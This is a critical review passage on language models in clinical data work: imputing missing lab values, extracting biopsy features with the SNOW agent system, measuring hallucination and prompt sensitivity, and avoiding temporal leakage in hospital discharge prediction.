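|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
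| missForest | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.437 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |

MICE clearly won on artificial data under MCAR and MAR. Under MNAR, the four methods were practically level, with Gemini marginally ahead.

The language models' lead on public data was largest under MNAR, but the simulation was most likely to remove high values. A conventional method fitted to mostly low blood pressures will guess too low, while a language model has learned from other data that 190 is possible. When doctors order a blood test only if they suspect a problem, the missing values are mostly low, and a language model's general knowledge about sick patients could push its guesses too high. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that their own simulations may not reflect how doctors choose tests.

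The comparison also omits the simplest method, giving every patient the column's average. That method was more accurate than GPT-4's estimates of vital signs for DALL-M. Without it, readers can't tell from an error of 0.185 how much the estimates reflect knowledge of the individual patient.

A smaller error also doesn't guarantee better predictions. Mangussi and colleagues didn't train prediction models on the filled-in data, but Zhang and colleagues did, using eight conventional methods to fill gaps in three clinical datasets. MICE and missForest consistently had the smallest errors, but no method consistently gave the best AUROC. On a COVID-19 dataset with values missing under MAR or MNAR, XGBoost sometimes did at least as well with the gaps left in as with most methods of filling them.

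### Memory or medical knowledge

Mangussi and colleagues attribute the language models' success on public data largely to prior exposure to that data. To bring out this effect, they asked Gemini to suggest the 20 public datasets, expecting it to name ones from its training text, and they included the dataset's name in the prompt for filling in missing values.

Language models memorize some public tables. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) introduced tests for this, and *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied them to newer models. On iris, a famous table of flower measurements, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly, while Llama-8B completed 5. The same tests found almost nothing on two other famous tables, but the 2025 paper's own method found signs of exposure, so a model may have seen a table even if it can't reproduce it verbatim. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*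 (2025) reports that GPT-4o reproduced the column names of a public heart disease table and added realistic rows. The names are good evidence of memorization, but the rows are weaker evidence unless they match real patients.

A language model could also do well without having memorized any row. Its training data includes facts such as that cholesterol rises with age and that kidney disease causes anemia, which help with any table that has meaningful column names. The artificial columns had no medical meaning and had never been on the internet, so either memorization or medical knowledge could explain the reversal. Some artificial tables also appear to contain exact copies of columns, which would favor MICE because a regression can recover a missing value exactly from the copy.

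The distinction matters to hospitals because their records have medical meaning but are not in the models' training text. Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the language models' advantage does not carry over to private data. That may be right, but every real dataset they tested was public.

The Wisconsin breast cancer data don't fit the memory explanation well. This table of 569 tumors is among the best known in machine learning, yet conventional methods beat all five language models on it in all nine settings. The team suggests that the table has too many columns and that splitting it into nine blocks broke up the relationships between columns. But the cervical cancer dataset also has 32 columns and needed 15 blocks, and at least one language model still beat the conventional methods on it in eight of nine settings.

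A more likely reason is that the Wisconsin columns nearly determine each other. They include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so a regression can recover a missing perimeter from the radius almost exactly. A language model that had memorized the rows could have matched that accuracy, which suggests that none of the five models could recall them well enough under this prompt. A well-known dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a language model an advantage. Developers can better predict whether one will help by checking how much the other columns already reveal about the missing values.

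### What counted as a hallucination

In early trials, some language models explained how they would fill the gaps, or described running a program, instead of returning numbers. Mangussi and colleagues therefore added rules to the prompt, including one that prohibited placeholders such as "NaN" (not a number) and "?". These are the usual ways to leave a cell blank, so the rule left a model no honest answer when it could not infer a value. The forced True/False answers in DALL-M have the same effect.

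If a reply had the wrong shape or still contained a blank, the program tried again up to three times, then filled the gaps with the column's average if those attempts failed. To study hallucination, the team measured how often this fallback occurred on artificial data. It occurred in 14.94% of cases with GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85% with Devstral 2, and never with Gemini, Claude or Xiaomi's MiMo. The team concluded that Gemini and Claude showed no evidence of hallucination.

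The fallback rate measures whether a model follows the required answer format. If a patient's true cholesterol is 290, a model that repeatedly answers "?" triggers the fallback and counts toward the hallucination rate, but a model that wrongly answers 180 does not. On the artificial data, Gemini's typical error under MCAR was a fifth of the column's range, even though its hallucination rate was zero.

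Mangussi and colleagues had the true values for every cell they deleted, so they could have counted large errors directly. For example, they could have reported how often each model missed by more than a quarter of the range, and how often it did so for cells where MICE came close to the true value.

### One guess or several

Recording even a good guess as a measurement causes problems. Suppose researchers want the average systolic blood pressure of 100 patients but have readings for only 50. Those readings average 130 with a standard deviation of 20, and the rest are missing completely at random. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 20/√50, or 5.5.

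Single imputation fills each gap with one value. If a program enters its best guess of 130 every time, the standard deviation falls to 14.1 and the table appears to hold 100 readings. The usual formula then gives a margin of 1.96 × 14.1/√100, or 2.8, which is half the earlier margin even though nobody has taken any new measurements.

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with values drawn from the plausible range, producing several complete tables. Suppose five such tables have averages of 127.8, 128.8, 130.0, 131.2 and 132.2, each with a standard deviation of about 20. A rule by the statistician Donald Rubin combines them:

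T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B,

where m is the number of tables, Ū is the average variance that each table gives for its own estimate, and B is the variance between the estimates. Here Ū is 20²/100 = 4 and B is 3.14, so T is 4 + 1.2 × 3.14 = 7.8. The margin is 1.96 × √7.8, which is 5.5 again.

Filling in a single guess can also distort the prediction for one patient. Suppose the downstream model gives Mrs. Varga a 10% risk of intensive care if her C-reactive protein is 6 and a 30% risk if it is 84. If her other data imply a 25% chance of the higher value, her risk is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. If the language model fills in 6, the predicted risk is 10%, and her doctors would not learn that it depends on a guessed result for a test nobody ordered.

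Asking a language model for a missing value five times helps only if its answers vary as much as the true value might. Mangussi and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. B would then be almost zero, so Rubin's rule would again give too small a margin.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) proposes testing whether the variation is adequate by checking whether a language model's uncertainty grows as more information is missing. The study used 400 general questions, each with a passage containing the answer. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered each question ten times with the whole passage, with parts of it, and with none of it.

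One measure of certainty was the share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, removing the passage reduced accuracy to 5%, but this share was still 52%. Entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread, tracked the loss of accuracy better. If five of ten answers agree, the share is 50% whatever the others are, but entropy is 0.69 if the other five also agree with each other and 1.50 if they all differ. Across all 400 questions, however, entropy explained at most about 6 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than the share did.

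Neither measure detects a model that is consistently wrong. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model was right with the passage but gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. One asked only what AFC stands for. The passage was about the Super Bowl, so the right answer was "American Football Conference", but without the passage the model answered "Asian Football Confederation". A model that always estimates Mrs. Varga's C-reactive protein at 6 would look just as certain.

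### Recovering results from diagnoses

A language model can help with missing results without guessing any patient's value. In *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 primary care patients in North Carolina. They wanted to calculate an index of bodily wear and tear, the share of ten measurements that are unhealthy, but patients typically lacked four of the ten. Clinicians had listed diagnoses that could stand in for a missing result. For example, if a patient had a diabetes diagnosis, a missing blood sugar test counted as unhealthy.

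The team asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to extend this list, giving it the test names and the clinicians' examples but no patient data. Its suggestions matched 514 diagnosis codes in the sample, and at least one of two clinicians approved 421 of them. An ordinary program then searched each patient's codes. A reviewer can trace every filled-in value to a recorded diagnosis and the rule that used it, which isn't possible with Gemini's guesses in the study of 29 datasets.

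Staff had already spent 100 hours searching 100 patients' charts by hand and had recovered 45 of 413 missing results. The program recovered 51 with the clinicians' original list, 83 with Gemini's additions, and 73 after the clinicians removed the additions they rejected.

Recovering more values isn't necessarily better. Nearly all the extra values were for C-reactive protein, where the program recovered 38 to 72 results, depending on the list, and the chart reviewers recovered 10. "Infection" was one of the search terms, and reviewers had dismissed matches such as a urinary tract infection. Clinicians rejected some of these codes, but in the full sample the program still marked 581 of 955 missing C-reactive protein results as unhealthy, which would be a surprising rate among primary care patients.

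The program could change a blank only to "unhealthy", so its errors also go in one direction. The median index rose from 0.33 to 0.40. Patients who see doctors more often receive more diagnoses, and so more unhealthy marks. The team then related the index to whether patients had visited an emergency department or stayed in a hospital during the same two years. A diagnosis made during the hospital stay could therefore supply the feature, which would be leakage in a prediction model. Lotspeich and colleagues suggest a stricter time window for future work, which would help if it ended at prediction time.

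The study's results also changed greatly between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025), Gemini's list without the clinicians' examples recovered 3 missing results. The corresponding list in the published version recovered 89. The team had changed the prompt and run it more than six months later, and can't say how much each change contributed. Anyone who uses such a list should save it, since the same prompt may not produce it again.

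### Checking a filled-in column

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on three datasets, on sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukemia. The datasets appeared after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorized them. The models predicted an outcome, but the design would also work for filling in missing values. With 10 training patients, both models had a higher AUROC than every conventional method on all three datasets. Bigan and Dufour then replaced the column names with codes such as C5, rescaled the numbers and removed all mention of medicine. The advantage disappeared, so the models had been using medical knowledge.

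Developers could hide known values in a famous public table and in their hospital's unpublished records, then have the language model and MICE fill them in, once with real column names and once with coded ones. If the language model beats MICE only on the public table, it is probably reproducing memorized data. If it also beats MICE on the hospital's records, but only with real names, it is using medical knowledge, which is what the hospital wants. Developers could also swap column names to test whether the model relies on the headings alone. If "albumin" and "creatinine" trade places and the model fills the creatinine column with typical albumin values, it is following the heading and ignoring the numbers below it.

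The hidden values should come from patients similar to those with missing values. For C-reactive protein, a laboratory could measure it in leftover blood from 100 patients whose doctors, like Mrs. Varga's, had not ordered the test. Developers should compare the language model's errors with those of MICE and the column average, separately for patients with and without the label.

They should also limit imputation to the information available at the bedside. *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, a study of bloodstream infections, excluded the outcome from its imputation model and filled gaps in the test data using only what that model had learned from the training data. A language model that receives 40 test patients in one block can use information from the other 39 to fill each patient's gaps, but Mrs. Varga's doctors would submit only her row.

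The prompt should allow the model to leave a cell blank. Developers then need to report both how many cells it filled and its error on them, because a model can reduce its error by filling only the easy ones. If it fills 600 of 1,000 hidden cells, a fair comparison is between its error and that of MICE on the same 600.

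## Agents that define and extract features from clinical notes: SNOW

SNOW is a group of language model agents, each with a narrow task, that read clinical notes, decide which features to define and extract their values for every patient. One agent checks the extracted values against the notes and sends faulty ones back, a step that DALL-M and FLAME lack.

Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) tested SNOW on 147 Stanford patients with prostate cancer. A model used the features SNOW extracted to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Much of the relevant information is in biopsy reports. A doctor takes thin cores of tissue from up to 14 regions of the prostate with a needle, and a pathologist describes how much of each core is cancer and how aggressive the cells look (the Gleason score). Oncologists and data scientists had spent about a year turning these reports into a table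 by hand, and the team wanted to know whether SNOW could replace that work.

### One biopsy feature in seven steps

The discovery agent reads notes and proposes features. One proposed feature was the percentage of the left apex medial core that is cancer, since a higher percentage means a larger tumor and a higher risk of recurrence. The instructions for extracting it were to look for phrases such as "comprising X% of the core" and return a whole number from 0 to 100.

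The extraction agent did this for all 147 patients, but left a blank where a report gave the tumor's length instead of a percentage. The validation agent compared the extracted values with the notes, found the blanks and rewrote the instructions. In these cases, the extraction agent should now calculate the percentage by dividing the tumor's length by the length of the whole core, which appears elsewhere in the report.

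The second attempt filled in the blanks but recorded a tumor as taking up 250% of its core. The report describes 2 mm of cancer in a 0.8 cm core, so the correct value is 2/8, or 25%. The extraction agent had apparently divided 2 by 0.8 without converting centimeters to millimeters. The validation agent attributed the error to a misplaced decimal point and instructed the extraction agent to double-check its calculations and cap all percentages at 100%.

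The validation agent accepted the feature after the third attempt. Three of the 147 values were missing, and the rest were between 0 and 100.

The validation agent helped by recovering values that the first instructions would have missed and rejecting an impossible one. But the cap is a bad repair, because it can turn 250% into 100%, which is just as false and much harder to notice. The published example lists four notes for the final check, but not the one that produced 250%, so that patient's value could now be 25% or 100%. The same mix-up of units also produces wrong values below 100%, which the cap doesn't change. For 1 mm of cancer in a 1.6 cm core, it gives 62.5% instead of 6.25%. Converting both lengths to millimeters first would have prevented the mix-up.

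The validation agent's chance of finding an error also depends on how many notes it reads. If an error affects 5% of notes and the agent reads four, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them contains the error.

To finish the table, a post-processing agent prepares the accepted values for the downstream model, and an aggregation agent combines them into summaries, such as the highest tumor percentage in any region or the share of cores with cancer. These summaries can be wrong more often than the values they combine. If each of 14 regions has a 2% chance of a falsely high percentage, about 25% of patients have at least one, and one may be enough to make the maximum wrong. A column of maximums therefore needs its own check, even if the columns it is computed from look accurate.

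### Eleven recurrences

The baseline data were demographics, the highest PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) before treatment, and an index of other illnesses. The team added three sets of features to this baseline in turn. For one set, a language model extracted the features using instructions written by clinicians.

| Features added to the baseline data | AUROC | Standard deviation over 50 repeats |
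|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.079 |
| Extracted by a language model to clinicians' instructions | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| SNOW | 0.761 | 0.046 |
| Made by clinicians | 0.771 | 0.036 |

The team also tried 14 methods that turn text into numbers without naming any features, and none improved on the baseline. Wang and colleagues conclude that SNOW matches expert performance without clinical expertise.

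But the cancer came back in only 11 of the 147 patients. The AUROC therefore rests on only 11 × 136 = 1,496 pairs of patients. The clinicians' lead of 0.010 over SNOW amounts to 15 pairs, so it would vanish if one patient with a recurrence moved up 15 places in SNOW's ranking. Moving one such patient from the bottom to the top would change the AUROC by 1/11, or 0.091, which is more than SNOW's whole gain over the baseline. (The team averaged results over separate test groups, so the exact counts differ a little.)

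A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.93 for SNOW's AUROC. All four models rank the same patients, so the differences between them are less uncertain than this interval suggests, but 11 recurrences are too few to show that two models are equally good. To estimate the AUROC to within 0.02, the team would need about 800 recurrences, which would require more than 10,000 patients like these.

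The much smaller standard deviations in the table measure only how much the AUROC varied across 50 splits of the same 147 patients into training and test groups. More splits would make the average more precise, but the data would still include only 11 recurrences. SNOW also produced 81 columns, more than seven for each recurrence, which raises the risk that a downstream model will find patterns that aren't real. The team reduced this risk by using a regression that shrinks or drops weak columns.

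In a later version of the study, SNOW has an AUROC of 0.767 and the clinicians' features 0.762. SNOW had been slightly behind in the first version, so their ranking means little. The first version also stressed that SNOW needed no human intervention, while the later one reports 12 hours to produce the table and 5 hours of clinician oversight, which is still about 48 times less expert work than the manual table took.

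The later version adds a much larger test, on 2,084 MIMIC-IV patients who had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. SNOW's features gave an AUROC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year, better than the baseline data or the automated text methods. This is stronger evidence that SNOW extracts useful information, provided that the notes existed at prediction time. Clinicians couldn't feasibly make features by hand for so many patients, so the test can't show whether SNOW matches them.

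Similar AUROCs also don't show that SNOW's values are similar to the clinicians'. SNOW could misread many cores and still rank the 11 recurrences about as well as the clinicians' table does. Comparing the values directly would be more informative. The Stanford table covers 147 patients with 14 regions each, so a program can compare up to 2,058 of SNOW's tumor percentages with the clinicians'.

*Tracing the Heart* (2026) describes a related system that links every heart failure feature to its evidence and has a restricted language model audit the result. Adding 70 features that the system scored against written criteria raised the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.963 for one type of heart failure and from 0.870 to 0.910 for another. The 500 patient records were dummy data, so no one could check the features against real patients. The two types are also defined by how much blood the heart pumps out with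 each beat, so any feature that captures that measurement would reveal the label.

### When the checker shares the mistake

A validation agent reads the same note as the extraction agent, and if both run on the same language model, they are likely to misread it in the same way. If the extraction agent gets 50 of 1,000 values wrong, a validation agent with an 80% chance of catching each error leaves 10 errors on average.

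Suppose instead that 30 of the 50 errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share. They might both take "no prostatic glandular tissue" to mean a core without cancer, when it means that the needle missed the gland. (SNOW handled this phrase correctly.) The validation agent approves all 30 and misses 4 of the other 20, so 34 errors remain. Because the agents share more mistakes, the validation agent reports only 16 problems instead of 40, and the table looks more accurate.

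Using a different company's model for the validation agent should help. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioral health notes, similarly develops its prompt on synthetic notes from GPT-4o and tests it on notes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that the prompt doesn't merely suit one model's style. But models from two companies can still make the same guess, as with DALL-M's neck veins.

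*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* used GPT-5 to assign procedure codes to brain tumor operations. GPT-5 produced nonexistent codes about as often as real codes that didn't apply. A program can look up every code and reject the nonexistent ones, but somebody has to read the report to notice a valid code for a procedure that the surgeon didn't perform. Similarly, a program can reject the 250% tumor value because it is impossible, but somebody has to check the note to notice that 62.5% is false.

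### Checking values against the note

In SNOW, the agent needs to give the position of the passage it quotes, so that a program can check which region's heading the passage falls under. Searching the patient's report for the quoted words would help DALL-M but isn't enough here, because a biopsy report may contain "50% of the core" several times. The search would succeed even if the agent took the phrase from the wrong region.

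Calculated values need a different check because they may not appear in the report. If a report gives only 2 mm and 0.8 cm, a search for "25%" would reject the right answer. The agent can instead quote both lengths with their units. Ordinary code can then convert the units and divide, which avoids mixing up millimeters and centimeters.

In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) combined text search with extra training to help Mistral Nemo, an open model, find listed features in notes that medical students had written for a US licensing exam. They first trained the model on notes with the correct answers, then penalized it for being confident about features experts hadn't marked and for missing ones they had. In 1,839 test notes with 20,360 features, hallucinated features fell from 3,081 to 311 and missed features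 from 6,376 to 708.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. After the first phase, which used only 100 notes, the model hallucinated 465 features and missed 957. That phase removed 2,616 of the 2,770 hallucinations eliminated overall, or 94%, before the team added the special penalty and 600 more notes.

The experiment also shows a limit of text search. Features extracted by every version of the model, including the untrained one, had to pass a "matching gate", a program that accepts a feature only if it finds the words in the note, allowing for misspellings and gaps. The untrained model's 3,081 hallucinations passed it. Many were presumably real phrases attached to the wrong feature, and some may not have been errors. When the team examined 1,430 features, it found 68 apparent false positives that matched a feature on the list but that the experts hadn't annotated.

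The error rate in a hospital would probably be higher than the final 1.5%. The exam notes cover only ten patient cases, and the model had seen other students' notes on all ten.

As a side effect, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.060 to 0.147 in the version trained on 100 notes. Nearly all of the new gap is underconfidence, because average confidence stayed at 0.84 while F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986 (0.986 − 0.84 = 0.146). A hospital that sends low-confidence values to clinicians would have them check more values than necessary, which takes extra time but is safer than checking too few.

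Some numbers don't need to pass through a language model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes generated an undocumented average body temperature. The team used the prompt to prohibit the model from adding new values and had nurses confirm every handover note. They still judged the risk unacceptable, so the system now displays vital signs directly from the record and uses the language model for narrative reports.

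An extraction agent also needs a way to report that a note doesn't mention a feature, which DALL-M's True/False template didn't offer. But once that option is added, it is easy to draw the line between "no" and "not stated" in different places. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) ran three differently worded prompts on the same 1,500 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, using two sizes of GPT-5.4. Each prompt asked for 17 findings and allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented".

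Murin measured how well the prompts agreed using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of notes on which two prompts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two prompts each answer "not documented" for 90% of notes and "yes" for the rest, they agree on 82% by chance alone. Actual agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of only 0.67. The median kappa in the study was 0.69 for one model and 0.68 for the other, so the larger model was no more consistent overall.

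When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", most of the disagreement disappeared. Answers from different prompts mostly matched on whether a note reports a finding, but differed on whether it rules the finding out or doesn't mention it. Developers can reduce this disagreement by accepting "no" only with a quoted denial, such as "Denies SOB" in Mrs. Varga's triage note.

Murin had no human answers to compare with, so agreement between prompts doesn't show that their answers are right. A questionnaire-style prompt kept answering "no" about cognitive impairment, for instance, where the other two answered "not documented". An automatic procedure rewrote that prompt to agree with the other two, which cut the number of such disagreements from 547 to 75. The other two may well have been right, but the same procedure would also remove a correct answer that only one prompt gives.

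The choice of model mattered more for a question with many possible answers. When asked to pick the main reason for admission from a list of 47, the two models differed on close to half of the notes, while rewording the prompt changed the answer in about one in eight. If a supplier updates the model, a hospital may therefore get a substantially different column from the same prompt.

Measuring the error rate without relying on another language model requires clinicians to check a sample of the extracted values against the notes. Quotations and a "not stated" option make this review faster. If a clinician checks 100 values and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The sample should also include enough of the rare answers. If 3% of patients have intraductal carcinoma, an aggressive form of prostate cancer, a random sample of 100 patients would include about three of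 them. Reviewing 50 patients marked "yes", 50 marked "no" and 50 marked "not stated" would be more informative. The "not stated" group takes longest to review because there is no passage to quote, so the clinician must read the whole note.

Error rates can differ greatly between columns of the same table, and a single average over all columns can hide this. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* tested several models against expert-checked breast cancer reports. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 56% to 60% for HER2, a protein that guides treatment, so at least four in ten of its positive results were wrong. GPT-5 nano missed many positive results for estrogen receptors, with a recall of 62%. Both are small models.

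Published accuracy figures may also leave out hallucinated values. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of agents in heart medicine, reports "conditional accuracy" above 90% on several vital signs for ClinNoteAgents, a multi-agent system like SNOW. If accuracy was measured only on notes that state a value, the figure excludes every value the system invents for notes that state none.

### Letting the data reject a feature

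SNOW's validation agent checks whether values agree with the notes, not whether the feature helps predict recurrence. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) use patients' outcomes to decide which features to keep. Their prediction model is a logistic regression on a handful of features, called concepts, which are questions such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" A language model proposes the questions and answers them for each patient.

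The method starts with about five concepts and repeatedly tries to replace one of them. It splits the patients at random, often in half, and shows the language model information from one half, including outcomes. The language model proposes a new concept and answers it for all patients. The other half then decides whether the new concept replaces the old one, with probability

α = min{ p(y_H | y_S, new) / p(y_H | y_S, old), 1 },

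where y_S are the outcomes in the half used for the proposal, y_H are those in the held-out half, and each p is how probable the held-out outcomes are under the model with the new or old concept. If the new concept makes the held-out outcomes more probable, it always gets in. If it makes them e² (about 7.4) times less probable, it gets in 14% of the time. These occasional steps backward keep the search from settling too early, and the models it passes through vote on the final prediction.

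Splitting the data lets the outcomes affect which concepts are accepted. A language model given no outcomes proposes many useless concepts, which makes the search slow and expensive. If it is given all the outcomes, the method accepts every proposal, in effect assuming that the model has already taken the evidence into account.

Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough patients, the procedure finds the concepts that predict best, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. This protects well against useless features but much less against false ones, because the procedure measures how well the language model's answers predict, whether or not they are true. The thyroid clinic's false marks for tiredness also predicted the disease in held-out patients, so the procedure would accept "Is the patient tired?" as a concept.

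The guarantee also requires more patients than many hospitals have. Half of SNOW's 147 patients would include five or six recurrences, which is too few to distinguish most good concepts from bad ones.

Feng and colleagues also warn against replacing yes-or-no answers with graded scores. If a bird has a blue breast, a person asked whether it is gray would answer 0, but a model might answer 0.2, which would hint at the species. A model would leak information in the same way if it gave a tiredness score of 0.2 to a patient who isn't tired but has just had a repeat thyroid test.

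### Coffee, litter and a driver's license

A generated feature should not change when someone adds an irrelevant sentence to the note. An extracted tumor percentage may pass this test easily, but features that require judgment, such as a risk score, are more likely to fail it.

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four language models to score the risk of hospitalization for 50 synthetic patients. Each profile began with 15 relevant features, such as diagnosis and sleep. They then added up to 50 details in batches of five, including eye color, favorite season and whether the person likes chocolate. They used four prompt styles and ran every combination five times, which produced 44,000 scores.

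The team measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with extra details and the score without them. Instability rose significantly with the number of details in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or 8 of 16 under the team's stricter threshold for multiple tests, although the team reports a significant increase across all models and prompts. The increase was significant under every prompt for GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four models, but under only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under none by the stricter threshold.

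The largest jump in instability in every model came with the first five details, and Panda and colleagues infer that even a little irrelevant information can shift a score. Part of that jump may be randomness, because the starting point is compared with itself and so has an instability of exactly zero. If a model's scores for an identical profile vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five scores will differ by about 2 points on average, even with no details added. Scoring the unchanged profiles a second time would show how much of the jump comes from randomness. Randomness can't explain a further rise between 5 and 50 details unless the scores also become more erratic.

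The models' explanations are more troubling. The models gave having a driver's license a weight of +0.5 as a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence", which is backwards, and being bilingual −0.5 as a possible protective factor. Picking up litter lowered the risk by 0.1 as a healthy lifestyle choice. Some of these weights were as large as those for age or even diagnosis, and their size and direction varied between patients. The team cautions that the stated weights may not reflect how a model reached its score. Some of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, could matter in psychiatry.

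The prompt probably made this worse. The "logical" style, which had the highest average instability, required contributions that add up exactly to the score. A model that has to assign a number to every detail will also assign one to irrelevant details, such as coffee. Developers can allow a weight of zero or, better, remove irrelevant text before asking for a score.

Developers could run a sharper test by adding a false detail to the notes, such as a sentence in 100 biopsy reports stating that the patient has "Brandvik's sign", which doesn't exist. An extraction agent that records the sign is reproducing the report accurately. If it also raises the tumor percentage or explains what the sign means for the prognosis, it is drawing unsupported conclusions from a made-up sign.

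A false detail can also enter through the instructions. When SNOW's discovery agent defines a feature, the extraction agent receives a request that implies the notes contain that information. Developers can test the extraction agent by requesting something that no prostate biopsy report contains, such as the patient's grip strength. It should return 147 blanks. Any value it returns instead is invented, so the test measures hallucination without anyone having to read a note.

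## Notes that reveal the future: predicting hospital discharge

Hospitals want to predict which patients will go home the next day so that they can plan beds and staff. Doctors often write their discharge plans in progress notes. If a note includes "home tomorrow with family", a model can predict the discharge very well by repeating a decision somebody has already made. Other notes reveal the discharge because staff wrote them after the prediction was due. An agent like SNOW's, which checks each value against the notes, could approve a feature taken from either kind of note, because the note supports the value.

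### One patient's notes

Mr. Lindqvist, an invented 58-year-old patient, undergoes planned spine surgery on Monday, May 4. At 18:00 that day, a downstream model must estimate the probability that he will go home on Tuesday.

| Time of event | Visible in the record | Text | Usable at 18:00 on Monday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 08:10 | Mon 08:15 | "Lives with wife, one step at front door" | Yes |
| Mon 12:30 | Mon 13:05 | "Decompression at one level, minimal blood loss" | Yes |
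| Mon 16:40 | Mon 16:45 | "Home tomorrow with family if pain controlled" | Depends on the model's purpose |
| Mon 17:00 | Mon 21:20 | "Walked to bathroom with one nurse" | No |
| Tue 08:30 | Tue 08:40 | "Pain 2/10, wife coming at 11" | No |
| Mon 12:30 | Fri 15:00 | Final billing code for the operation | No |

The nurse helped Mr. Lindqvist walk at 17:00 but typed the entry at 21:20. A filter on event time would keep the entry, although nobody could have read it at 18:00. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes nurses who record observations after a shift and estimate when they made them. If many entries carry an exact hour, such as 08:00:00, the software may have filled in a planned time. A timestamp can also show when somebody created an entry or last changed it, and developers need to find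 out which.

The surgeon's plan was in the record by 16:45, so using it isn't leakage. A bed manager who wants to know how many beds will be free on Tuesday should use it. But it doesn't help the hospital find patients who could go home and whom nobody has considered for discharge yet, because staff write such a plan only after considering the patient. Like the count of Mrs. Varga's blood pressure readings, it depends on staff having already reacted. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing an observable sign of clinicians' judgment in advance and testing the model on predictions made before that sign appears. For discharge, the sign could be the first mention of a plan to send the patient home. The patients who remain in such a test differ from the original group, so a drop in the score doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on the plan.

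Suppose a language model reads the notes and returns "ready for discharge: yes". It may have copied the surgeon's plan, used Tuesday's note about the wife's arrival, or inferred the answer from the small operation and the help at home. The table shows the same "yes" in each case, and the column name suggests a medical assessment. Developers can store the supporting quotation with each value, but a language model can use a sentence without quoting it, so they also need to record when the latest text in the prompt became visible.

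### Two studies of spine surgery

A team at the University of California, Irvine, tried to remove such cues before training. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* and *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) both describe models that predict next-day discharge after planned spine surgery at one medical center. Cho and colleagues report 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which (22%) ended the day after surgery. The training, validation and test sets in the other paper add up to the same total, so the papers probably describe the same patients and don't independently confirm each other.

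The team first trained BioClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text, to predict discharge from notes they had filtered by date. They applied SHAP, a method that assigns each input word a share of the prediction. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" had some of the largest effects. The team masked words that were in the top 1% by influence and also on a prepared list of discharge terms, then trained the same kind of model again.

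| Model using only notes | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| After masking | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Predicting a 22% chance of discharge for every patient would score about 0.17. After masking, the model ranked patients slightly worse and missed more discharges, but its probabilities were closer to the outcomes.

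Cho and colleagues attribute the change to reduced reliance on discharge words. They acknowledge that they didn't mask random words for comparison, so hiding any influential text might have had a similar effect. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing* also describes giving the rarer outcome extra weight in training, which tends to make predicted probabilities too high, so anything that lowered them could improve the Brier score. Cho and colleagues masked only the training notes, so a model that learned to associate the mask itself with discharge would miss discharges in the test notes.

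The paper's most dramatic result is harder to accept, because the figures from before and after masking don't seem to come from the same data. When the team combined the notes with tabular data, boosted trees found 73% or 82% of the next-day discharges, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. After masking, all three tree-based models predicted that nobody would go home the next day, and the paper attributes this collapse to the masking. When a model predicts that every patient will stay, its precision for that prediction equals the share of patients who stayed. The published precision is 0.96, which implies that only 4% went home, compared with 22% in the data used before masking.

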